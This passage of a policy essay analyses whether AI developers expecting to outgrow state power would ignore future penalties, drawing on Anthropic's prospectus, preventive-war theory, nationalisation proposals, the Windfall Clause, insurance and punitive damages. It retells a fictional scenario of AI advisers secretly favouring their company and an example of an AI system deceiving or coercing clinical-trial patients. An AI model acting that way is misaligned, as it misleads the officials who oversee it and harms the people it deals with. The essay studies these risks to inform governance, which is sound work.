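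The prospectus, which Anthropic made public on 26 October, contains many warnings about the government. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic warned that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse when deciding on contracts and visas. It also mentioned an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, a possible return of the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed in June, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

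These warnings are not strong evidence against discounting, because investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn of changes in policy, especially if they work for the government. Most of the risks Anthropic lists could also arise within a year or two, soon enough that even a developer expecting a fast takeoff would have to deal with them.

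Seizure by the government is a different kind of risk, because it would end any plan to outgrow the state. Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the prospectus's political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the company may still have left out the risk that the government would seize it for far less than its target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The US constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, as long as it pays "just compensation", so the government could take control without first proving that the company had broken a law. The two sides may disagree about how much compensation is just.

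A developer's insurance purchases may reveal more about its beliefs than its disclosures do. Directors who expected the courts to be powerless by 2032 would pay little for insurance against judgments in that year, while directors who expected to be in court would want as much as they could get. But directors might also lack insurance because nobody would sell it to them. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A researcher would therefore have to look at which policies the directors turned down as well as which ones they hold.

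### The dropped commitments to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks of its models. The commitments had been part of a policy it first published in September 2023. Amodei defended dropping them as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the current version relies on published risk reports and outside reviewers.

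The old commitments were looser than many people remember. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the 2023 text only implied a pause and allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Anthropic had already replaced some numerical limits with vaguer thresholds in October 2024. SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, then lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

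Competition is enough to explain why a company would abandon such a promise. If it pauses alone, it falls behind its competitors, and in Gan's model one company's restraint does little to reduce the danger. Anthropic's other statements fit this explanation. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, if developers around the world agreed to it and the agreement could be enforced. A company that wanted to escape all enforcement would take a risk by asking for it, although it might still ask if it thought such an agreement would never happen.

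The change is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat future law, since no law required the company to pause and no regulator was going to make it. Fear of lawsuits might even have encouraged Anthropic to drop the promise. If a developer breaks its own written commitment, people suing it for negligence can use the breach as evidence, and the developer can avoid this by withdrawing the commitment beforehand. A company that takes lawsuits seriously could therefore make the same decision as one that ignores them.

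Anthropic's conduct with a large lead would help distinguish between the explanations. If competition is what keeps it from pausing, it should slow down when its rivals fall far behind, and it should accept an enforceable limit that binds everyone. A developer trying to get beyond the law's reach would use the lead to go faster and would find reasons to reject the limit. The White House accord does not test this, because it did not require its signatories to slow down.

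### Systems that stay inside the company

Developers increasingly use AI for their own research, as the belief predicts. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

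That is a competitive reason, and any company with a useful research tool would use it. Amodei likewise described the heavy spending on automated research as ordinary business. A company can also use a model for research while selling the same model to customers. The prediction is that a developer will keep its best systems to itself. General figures on how much research AI does cannot confirm that prediction, because they include research done with models that are also sold.

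The delayed release of Anthropic's model Mythos comes closer to what the belief predicts. Amodei counts the delay among the things the company did for safety at a high commercial cost. But an outsider cannot tell whether a developer is holding back a dangerous model until it has better safeguards or to gain an advantage, because in both cases the company has a powerful system that the public cannot use.

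Gaps in the rules are another possible cause of secrecy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for creating a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility. When rules cover releases but barely cover internal use, a company that fully intends to obey them still has a reason to release less. The hesitation Fortune expected from OpenAI would have the same result. A developer could therefore become more secretive in response to regulation it takes seriously.

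Knowing who gets to see a developer's unreleased systems would help explain why it hasn't released them. A developer that wants to get beyond the government's reach has a strong reason to hide a model from the government, while one that delays a release for safety, or because it lacks the computing power to serve customers, has little reason to. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This counts against concealment if the evaluators can examine the most capable internal systems and tell a regulator what they find.

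## Why a government that expects to be overtaken has reason to act first

If a developer can foresee that it will outgrow the state, officials may foresee it too, and they still control the police, the courts and the electricity supply. This is the strongest reply to the argument that such a developer can ignore future rules. While the government is still stronger, it can seize the company, shut it down or force it into a partnership, instead of waiting to see whether it can enforce its rules later. This would be preventive action, which a party takes while it can still succeed because it expects to grow weaker. Political scientists have studied preventive action mainly as a cause of war.

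### Why a promise would not reassure the government

James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things both sides want, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. Rational states might still fight if they hide how strong or determined they are, or if they cannot trust each other to keep the settlement.

When one side is gaining strength, it would like to promise not to use that strength later to demand more, and both sides would prefer such a guarantee to a fight. But both know the promise would be worthless once the rising side was dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The declining side may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

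In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. The declining side has reason to act first if it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, even if it does not fear an attack. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Similarly, a government may have reason to act against an AI company even if it does not fear a coup, because in five years it would have to settle for whatever taxes and safety rules the company would accept.

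Companies can normally make binding promises because courts enforce their contracts. Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers with no sheriff. When a company deals with its government, the government is both the sheriff and one of the two parties. If the company outgrows the government, nobody can enforce the company's promise to keep obeying the law.

### How large the shift in power has to be

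Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a shift in power makes a peaceful bargain impossible. Two parties divide a stream of benefits. Either can use force to secure an expected share of it, but force destroys some of the benefits. If party 1 is gaining strength and party 2 is losing it, bargaining breaks down when

δ × M1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

B is the total value of the benefits, M1 and M2 are what each party could secure by force, and δ is the weight the parties give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much party 1 gains in strength from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two parties save by not fighting. When the gain is larger than the surplus, party 1 cannot credibly offer enough to keep party 2 from fighting, even if it hands over everything it has today.

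For patient parties in a fight where the winner takes all, the condition becomes

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the declining party's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that a fight destroys.

Suppose, for illustration, that control of a leading company's AI is worth 100. The government would certainly win a confrontation today, but a forced takeover would destroy a quarter of the value because researchers would resign and projects would stall. Acting now therefore leaves the government with 75. If the government expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% in two years (s = 0.2), the company could then expect 60 from a fight, which is 80% of 75. The company would accept no less than that in a settlement, leaving the government with 40, so the government does better by acting now. If the government instead expects s to be 0.8, the company could insist on only 15,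 and the government would keep 85 by waiting.

At s = 0.2, a deal that permanently gives the company 20 and the government 80 would be better for both than a takeover. But nothing would stop the company from insisting on 60 two years later.

| Government's expected chance of winning later (s) | Largest loss of value at which acting now still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
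| 0.2 | 44% |

This s is roughly the quantity that reduces the developer's expected penalty. If the developer and the government make the same forecast, the developer with the least to fear from a fine in 2032 is also the one most at risk of a government takeover in 2027.

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so a slow decline may never meet it. A government whose chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year can keep waiting and bargaining, whereas in a fast takeoff, the whole shift could happen between two elections. However, *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models shifts lasting any number of periods, finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war.

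A government may also act because staying ahead costs too much. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the government might then have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". A government trying to stay ahead of an AI company would similarly have to pay for its own AI, inspectors and security year after year.

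The United States never launched that war, and the Soviet Union built its nuclear force. A government with a reason to act first may still not do so. Fearon was similarly cautious about the First World War. He thought fear of Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914, but that it would be hard to blame the war on this fear alone.

### What the developer should expect

A developer that expects to outgrow the state should still expect some chance that the government will take it over first, and even a small chance is expensive. In the earlier example, the developer's stake in the race was worth $1.25 trillion. If racing ahead makes an uncompensated seizure one percentage point more likely, the developer loses $12.5 billion on average, more than four times the $3 billion expected penalty for skipping its tests. An increase of four percentage points would cancel its gain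 from skipping them.

The risk of a government takeover makes the developer more careful only if care makes a takeover less likely. Three months of tests may reassure officials who worry about accidents, but those who worry about the company's power will care mainly about the delay. A developer that expects a takeover whatever it does has no extra reason to run the tests, and it may hurry to outgrow the state before that happens. Threatening a takeover can backfire just as threatening a law can, and more easily, because the developer could lose its whole stake.

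The developer may also get little warning, because a company that knows a takeover is coming can send copies of its model weights abroad. Powell shows that the advantage of moving first can be enough to rule out a settlement, since whoever waits risks letting the other side move first. If a fight would destroy a quarter of the value at stake, a settlement is ruled out when moving first instead of second raises a party's chance of winning by more than 33 percentage points.

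The developer could also give up some of its strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit or hand over the sources of its new power to avoid an attack. In Chadefaux's model, from *Bargaining over power* (2011), shifts in power never lead to war if both sides are fully informed and can negotiate over what makes them powerful. States create demilitarised zones and abandon weapons programmes for this reason. An AI company could let the government hold part of its computing power, or give officials a way to switch off its data centres. In the invented example, any arrangement that keeps the government's chance of winning above two thirds removes its reason to act. The government might achieve the same by forcing the company into a partnership.

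Such concessions are dangerous for the company because each one weakens its position in the next negotiation. Powell finds that small shifts in power need not lead to a fight, but that a sudden large one can. If a fight destroys a quarter of the value, the shift has to be about 33 percentage points to make fighting certain. Admitting a few more inspectors changes the balance of power slightly. Handing over the weights could change it all at once and leave the company with little to bargain with, so the company may resist that concession most strongly, even though it would reassure the government most.

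### When officials do not see it coming

This argument assumes that officials share the developer's forecast. Officials who put s at 0.95 will act only if a takeover would destroy less than 5% of the value, however sure the developer is of escaping. The developer with the least to fear is therefore one that expects to outgrow the state when officials don't expect it to.

Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows how such a disagreement can last. On the eve of the war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Russia made no real concessions, and Japan attacked.

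An AI company with a powerful unreleased system has even less reason to explain itself, because doing so could bring on the takeover. If it does make claims about its strength, officials may not believe them. In Fearon's model, the other side learns nothing from a claim that the speaker loses nothing by making, since the speaker will say whatever gets the best response. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies, yet even he is unsure what they have. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he writes that many people suspect the companies of predicting catastrophe to push up their value before they sell shares. He says outsiders can only wonder whether the companies are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both.

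Officials therefore need their own evidence. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the White House accord of September 2026 did little to provide that evidence because it named no public authority to receive the companies' reports.

Doubt also gives officials a defensible reason to wait. If a president seized a company worth more than a trillion dollars because of a forecast, and no takeoff followed, the seizure would have done great damage for nothing. The evidence should improve as a takeoff approaches, but if the takeoff is fast, the government may have only a few months left to act on that evidence.

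### When acting costs too much

A government that depends on the company has more to lose from a takeover. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) uses the term "mutual capture" for an American strategy that ties the state to a few private firms, which answer to their shareholders. If the army and the tax office ran on one company's AI, a bungled takeover might destroy half the value, which is too much even at s = 0.2. This dependence is likely to grow just as the danger becomes clear. Early on, officials could act without doing much damage but have little proof that they need to. By the time they have that proof, acting may do too much damage.

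Shutting down the leading AI company could hand the lead to another country, whereas a merger under government control might keep it at home. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional example of such a merger. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government fears that China will overtake the US, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

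By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another leading company. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would collapse the economy and give China the lead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The AI systems behind that advice all run on Apex's technology and secretly favour the company. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to.

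The story is simplified and depends on nobody discovering what the AI systems are doing, but it shows a real gap in the reply. The government in the story acts early, as the theory of preventive action implies it should, and still loses power because the partnership brings the company inside the state.

Another country might also act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that one of them will attack before another succeeds. A company that had nothing to fear from its own government could still be the target of such an attack. Its government might also take control of the company, either to reassure a foreign rival or to defend the company.

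### When the head of government joins the company

Powell also models a country in which two factions have different interests and one of them holds power. If winning a costly war would make the ruling faction more likely to stay in power, it may choose to fight even when a settlement would leave the country richer, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total.

A president could gain from an alliance with the leading AI company even if it makes the state as a whole poorer. Suppose that whoever holds office controls 80% of the state's resources and the opposition controls 20%. A president with even odds of staying in office can then expect to control half, on average. If the alliance raises those odds to 90%, the president can expect 74% of whatever the company leaves for the state. The president therefore gains as long as the company takes less than about 32% of the total.

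Under such an alliance, the state keeps its authority but ordinary regulation ends. In the expected penalty p × s × F, s stays high while p falls close to zero for the company the president protects. Its rivals may face stricter enforcement than before. A developer that expects this has more reason to spend money on winning the president's goodwill than on tests.

nonplus estimates that such an alliance is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. Company leaders acting alone would face their own government as the main obstacle. An alliance removes that obstacle, and the company has something to offer in return. Davidson and colleagues warn that a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts the leader's commands first, despite legal limits. Unlike soldiers, such a system might never refuse an illegal order.

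The government's power to act first may protect the public from a company, or the president and the company's leaders may bargain over it. The outcome depends on whether courts, legislators and officials can stop the president from using that power for private ends.

### The case for nationalisation, and the worry about it

Nationalisation became a mainstream subject in American politics in 2026, though the main proposals were about sharing wealth as much as keeping control. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. His office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay every American more than $1,000. An independent commission would vote the shares and could block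 decisions it thought harmful to the public.

President Trump also proposed a government stake in AI companies, but Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how large it should be or how it would be used. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to use the shares to pay into Trump Accounts, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund. Sanders had no official cosponsors at that point. Some company leaders accepted part of the idea. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for a public wealth fund, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income.

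A public stake without votes would barely change a developer's decision about its tests. If the public owned half the shares, private shareholders would bear only half of a fine and receive only half of the gain from skipping the tests. With voting shares, the commission could order the tests as long as the company still obeyed its shareholders. Sanders also argued for this kind of control, saying that the public must be able to slow AI down.

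Ackerman's argument is closer to the theory of preventive action. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and its ownership a "sovereignty question" that the people must win. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry, to take the companies without paying for them. He wrote his follow-up partly because readers had taken his first column as a call for a bailout. He acknowledges that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

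If the government pays a fair price for the company, shareholders lose little and the threat of a takeover hardly deters them, although executives still lose control. Seizure without compensation frightens shareholders far more, but it also gives the company the strongest reason to hide its progress and hurry.

The proposals drew opposition from several directions. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places them in a long line of calls for political control of new technologies, always justified by safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for welcoming government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

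Another worry is that nationalisation would transfer dangerous power to the government without dividing it. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch expected the executive branch to gain great control over which models companies release and what goals those models are given, and found this concerning too. A president with that control would not need to bargain with a company's chief executive.

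Fortunato argues that the Chinese state has gone as far as abolishing the distinction between public and private power, which removed the tension between them. Under those conditions, a developer has little hope of outgrowing the state, but citizens have no independent company or regulator to counter the government.

Sanders's bill is meant to avoid this by dividing control. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. This would make it harder for a president to fill the commission with allies, but it would also take time, and a government that expected to be overtaken within two years might be unwilling to wait.

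## Penalties and promises that fall due before or after power shifts

A government that does not want to seize an AI company could make its penalties due sooner. The expected penalty is p × s × F, where s, the chance that the state keeps its authority, depends on when the payment is due. A developer might put s at 0.2 for 2032 and at 0.99 for next March. If it is otherwise sure to owe $10 billion, the expected penalty is $2 billion if payment is due in 2032 and $9.9 billion if it is due in March. Moving the due date from 2032 to March therefore has about the same effect as making the fine five times as large.

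A promise that falls due late has the same weakness. The Windfall Clause, a promise by AI developers to give away part of any extremely large profits, takes full effect only after a company has become dominant.

### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that developers voluntarily sign a binding contract to share such profits with the world, including people who lose their jobs to AI. They measured profits against the output of the whole world economy, so that the promise would still make sense if AI made the economy much larger. They offered these rates as an illustration:

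| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would give away nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

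The promise costs a company little when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected payments have a present cost of $649 million. In return, the company immediately gains goodwill, which may help it recruit researchers and make governments less likely to tax it heavily or expropriate it. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that signing would be a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions.

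But a developer that expects to outgrow the state expects to pay less for the same goodwill. If it thinks a court could make it pay in only a fifth of the futures in which it wins, the promise has an expected cost of $130 million. The developers least likely to pay have the most to gain from signing, so a signature is poor evidence that a company will keep its promise.

The clause also requires large payments only if a company has become enormously rich, which is when the state is most likely to have lost its authority over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that such a company would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world" and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested choosing courts with a wide reach and giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. But they regarded the survival of the rule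 of law as a broader problem that their proposal could not solve.

Only the payments in the clause's 1% bracket fall due earlier. A company that earned $1 trillion in the same economy would pay $7.3 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues included these payments partly as evidence that the company meant to be bound, which the company would then find harder to deny later. If it refused to pay, the recipients could also sue before the full windfall arrived. In a fast takeoff, though, a company might pass through this bracket in a few months.

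### When breaking the promise costs less than keeping it

The recipients could struggle to enforce the clause even in an honest court. When a company breaks a contract, English courts usually award damages that should leave the other side as well off as if the company had kept it. But damages cover only losses that both sides knew, when they signed, were not unlikely. If a loss depends on a future event, the court estimates the chance of it happening and awards nothing if that chance is merely speculative. A judge who heard the case a year before the windfall might find it absurd that one company could soon earn 1% of the world's output. The recipients would have to prove otherwise with technical evidence that the company holds.

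Instead of awarding damages, the court can order the company to keep its promise, but it may refuse if it considers damages adequate. It will also refuse if the recipients gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with someone who acted in good faith. A company close to a windfall could therefore sell its technology to a firm that made no such promise.

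O'Keefe and colleagues thought such a sale would gain the company nothing, because the price counts as profit that the company has to share. This is true if the windfall is already certain when the company sells, but a company that sells before then can owe less. A company with a one-in-ten chance of earning $5 trillion would owe $49 billion on average. If it sells that chance for $500 billion, it stays in the 1% bracket and owes $2.3 billion.

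The company could also refuse to pay. Suppose it owes $488 billion and a court case would cost it $10 billion whatever the result. If the recipients have a 50% chance of winning and collecting, refusing costs the company $254 billion on average. Refusing is cheaper than paying unless that chance exceeds about 98%.

Better drafting could help a little. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, though the company would want sceptics on the panel. It could state that both sides consider a windfall a real possibility, though a court might strike this out as an excessive penalty. The company could also promise shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

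Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any clause could be drafted well enough to withstand a company with so much money. A company that owes trillions can spend trillions looking for a loophole, while the drafters have to write the clause years earlier, when a windfall still seems unlikely. In Leike's hypothetical figures, the drafters spend $10 million to protect $10 trillion, a ratio of one to a million. He could think of no court case nearly so unequal. When American states won $206 billion from tobacco companies, the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. When McDonald's sued two activists for libel, they spent about £30,000 and the company spent several million dollars, which is less than a thousand times as much.

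Leike's ratio is probably too high. A company can save only what it owes, and under the illustrative brackets, a company that earned $11 trillion in the 2060 economy would owe about $1.7 trillion. Each additional lawyer also adds less than the one before, and governments that stood to receive some of the money might help pay for the case against the company. But even a ratio a hundred times smaller than Leike's would be more than ten times the ratio in the McDonald's case.

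Cullen O'Keefe suggested several improvements in reply to Leike. The contract could name a small number of recipients, so that each has enough at stake to sue. It could also require the developer to pay the legal costs of anyone who enforces it. This would reduce the developer's advantage in a lawsuit, but a court would still have to make the developer pay.

O'Keefe also suggested borrowing terms from loan agreements, such as rules about the company's accounts and the country where it is based. These terms also depend on courts, but the company might break them years before the windfall, for instance by moving abroad. The recipients could then sue while the courts were still strong enough to enforce them.

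He thought the best solution was to turn the promise into securities, which are financial assets that people can trade. A charity could then sell its securities today and spend the money, leaving the buyers with the risk that the company never pays. The developer would still have paid nothing, and the buyers would eventually need a court to collect. They would have some power without a court, because a company that cheats investors may find it hard to raise money again, but a company with $5 trillion in profits may not need to raise any.

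### What the promise does to a race

If companies trust the winner to pay, the promise could make them more careful long before anyone earns a windfall. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes, provided that all its competitors have signed too. Losing is then less painful, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. This has the same effect as lowering the enmity between companies from e to

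e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × k)

where k is how much a company dislikes seeing the prize go to those causes. At k = 0 it is as happy as if it had kept the money, and at k = 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

If the winner gives away everything, no company gains by finishing first, so they all take full precautions. For two companies that know each other's capabilities, with e at 0.5 and the maximum capability μ at 2, the risk of disaster falls from 23% to zero, and both are better off signing as long as k is below about 0.4. They have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

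Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays. They mention that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but say only that companies have a powerful incentive to find a way to make the promise credible. Their results concern whether a company would withdraw during the race, once it learned who was ahead, and they find that it rarely would. The leader might want a weaker clause, but it would still prefer the original to none, because without one its rivals would push harder and the leader would have to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

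Once the race is over, the winner no longer has that reason to pay, because it has already benefited from a safer race and paying would only lose it money.

The companies may doubt that the winner will keep a promise to give away the whole prize. If they think the chance that it will is s, the promise has the same effect in the model as a fully believed promise to give away the fraction s. With k at 0.4, a promise that the companies mostly believe (s = 0.8) removes most of the danger, lowering the risk of disaster to 7%. At s = 0.2 the risk is 20%, which is hardly better than with no promise.

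### Deposits, insurance and licences

A government that wants to rely less on the developer's future obedience has several ways to make it pay earlier:

| Obligation | What the developer pays or loses | When | Trigger | Does it bind a developer that expects to escape later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money that the state already holds | Before training a model | The developer cannot prove that it ran the tests | Yes, up to the size of the deposit |
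| Compulsory insurance | A premium | Every year | The developer builds or uses a dangerous model | Yes, but only for harm that the insurer covers |
| Licence | Permission to continue | At each renewal | Tests are missing or show a danger | Yes, until it no longer needs permission |
| Punitive damages | A sum based on the catastrophe it risked | After a smaller accident | Victims win in court | Only if the accident and the judgment come early enough |

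The penalties a state can impose today are tiny compared with the $1 billion that the developer in the invented example saves by skipping its tests. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A federal proposal would charge $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

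The state doesn't have to collect a deposit after a violation, because the developer hands over the money before training a model and gets it back when it proves that it ran the tests. A developer that skips the tests is certain to lose the deposit, provided that it cannot fake the proof, whereas it would pay an ordinary fine only if the state caught it, which had a 30% chance of happening in the example. The deposit therefore only has to exceed the $50 billion that the developer hopes to gain in the race, while the fine had to exceed $167 billion.

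But $50 billion is more than half of what Anthropic raised in its record share offering. At an interest rate of 3%, tying it up would cost even a careful developer $1.5 billion a year, more than the tests themselves. A deposit of a few billion dollars would be easier to introduce but too small to change the developer's decision. The state also has to decide quickly whether to return the money. If it holds the deposit for ten years in case the model does harm, a developer that has won the prize by then can afford to lose it.

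Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for harm that has not happened yet, at a premium based on the insurer's forecast instead of the developer's. A developer may privately think it will never have to obey a court, but this does not lower its premium if the insurer expects the courts to keep working, so the regulator does not have to find out what the developer believes.

Ordinary insurance policies are little use against AI catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes requiring each of the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover specifically for catastrophes. From conversations with insurers, he expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount, compared with 0.5%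 or less for typical cyber insurance. Insurers would probably not sell cover much above $500 million. The government might then have to encourage developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly.

Even at a premium rate of 10%, a $2 billion policy costs only $200 million a year, so no discount on one year's premium could pay for $1 billion of tests. The insurer has more influence if it can refuse to cover a developer that skips the tests, because the developer then cannot legally operate. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases its premiums on what it finds. In 1896, fire insurers founded the association behind many American fire codes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation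 and Adoption*. But insurers are currently moving away from AI, as the title suggests.

Insurance premiums could also rise before the danger increases. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a proposal by Gabriel Weil to make developers buy more insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities.

Trout warns that the largest companies would try to insure themselves through subsidiaries, and proposes forbidding this. A developer that pays premiums to its own subsidiary has lost nothing if it later escapes the state's control. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, favours a mutual insurer that puts the leading companies' own money at stake, enforces standards and has members review one another's incidents. Each member would then have a reason to stop the others from being careless.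 But if the members all expect to outgrow the state, their mutual may base its premiums on that forecast and charge too little.

Insurers don't charge for harm they will never have to pay for. Trout thinks no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, so the premium doesn't include harm above that amount. It also doesn't include harm in futures where the courts have stopped working, because nobody could make the insurer pay.

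A licence can work even if it costs the developer far less than the prize is worth. In the example, skipping the tests is worth $50 billion because the developer can use its model three months sooner. If it may not use the model until a regulator has seen the test results, it gains nothing by skipping the tests. The licence has to cover use inside the company, or the developer could use the untested model for research while it waits. The regulator also needs a way to detect unlicensed use, such as inspecting large data centres.

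The threat of losing a licence works as long as the developer needs to renew it. Yearly renewals may be too far apart in a fast takeoff, so it would be safer for the licence to expire whenever a model reaches a new level of capability. But even then, a developer that expects to be beyond the state's control before the next renewal has no reason to worry about it.

### Making developers pay for near misses

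Lawsuits usually come too late for the largest harms. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that these make up most of the expected harm from AI. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable only when a model causes catastrophic harm, so victims in those cases would not need to prove a defect. That would make the cases easier to win, but damages may be hardest to collect after a catastrophe.

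Weil would have courts act earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The developer could not have known in advance that the system would do nothing worse, and Weil wants it to pay for that risk as well. Each victim would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages of

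S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the harm too large to compensate, multiplied by its probability. The court would assess N by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total for all victims. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the larger danger, and EA is the average EP for all the injuries. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the larger danger, EP is 1. If the same precautions reduce the larger danger by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

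Weil supposes that the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If the court values 8 billion lives at $10 million each, N is $80 billion, which is what all the victims together would get. A victim with 1% of the total compensation and an average kind of injury would get $800 million. Juries would have to rely on experts and tests of the system to estimate the probability, and an estimate of one in ten million would cut the total to $8 billion.

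An $80 billion penalty outweighs the $50 billion gain from skipping the tests if the tests would have removed the danger and the developer is sure to face a smaller accident that leads to a judgment. If it sees only an even chance of that, it expects to pay $40 billion and skips the tests. At one chance in ten, matching the effect of a certain $80 billion penalty would take an award of $800 billion, which few companies could pay.

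The judgment also has to come while the state can still enforce it. If an accident happens next year and the lawsuit takes four years, the developer may outgrow the state before the case ends. A court could reduce this risk by making the developer set money aside when the case begins.

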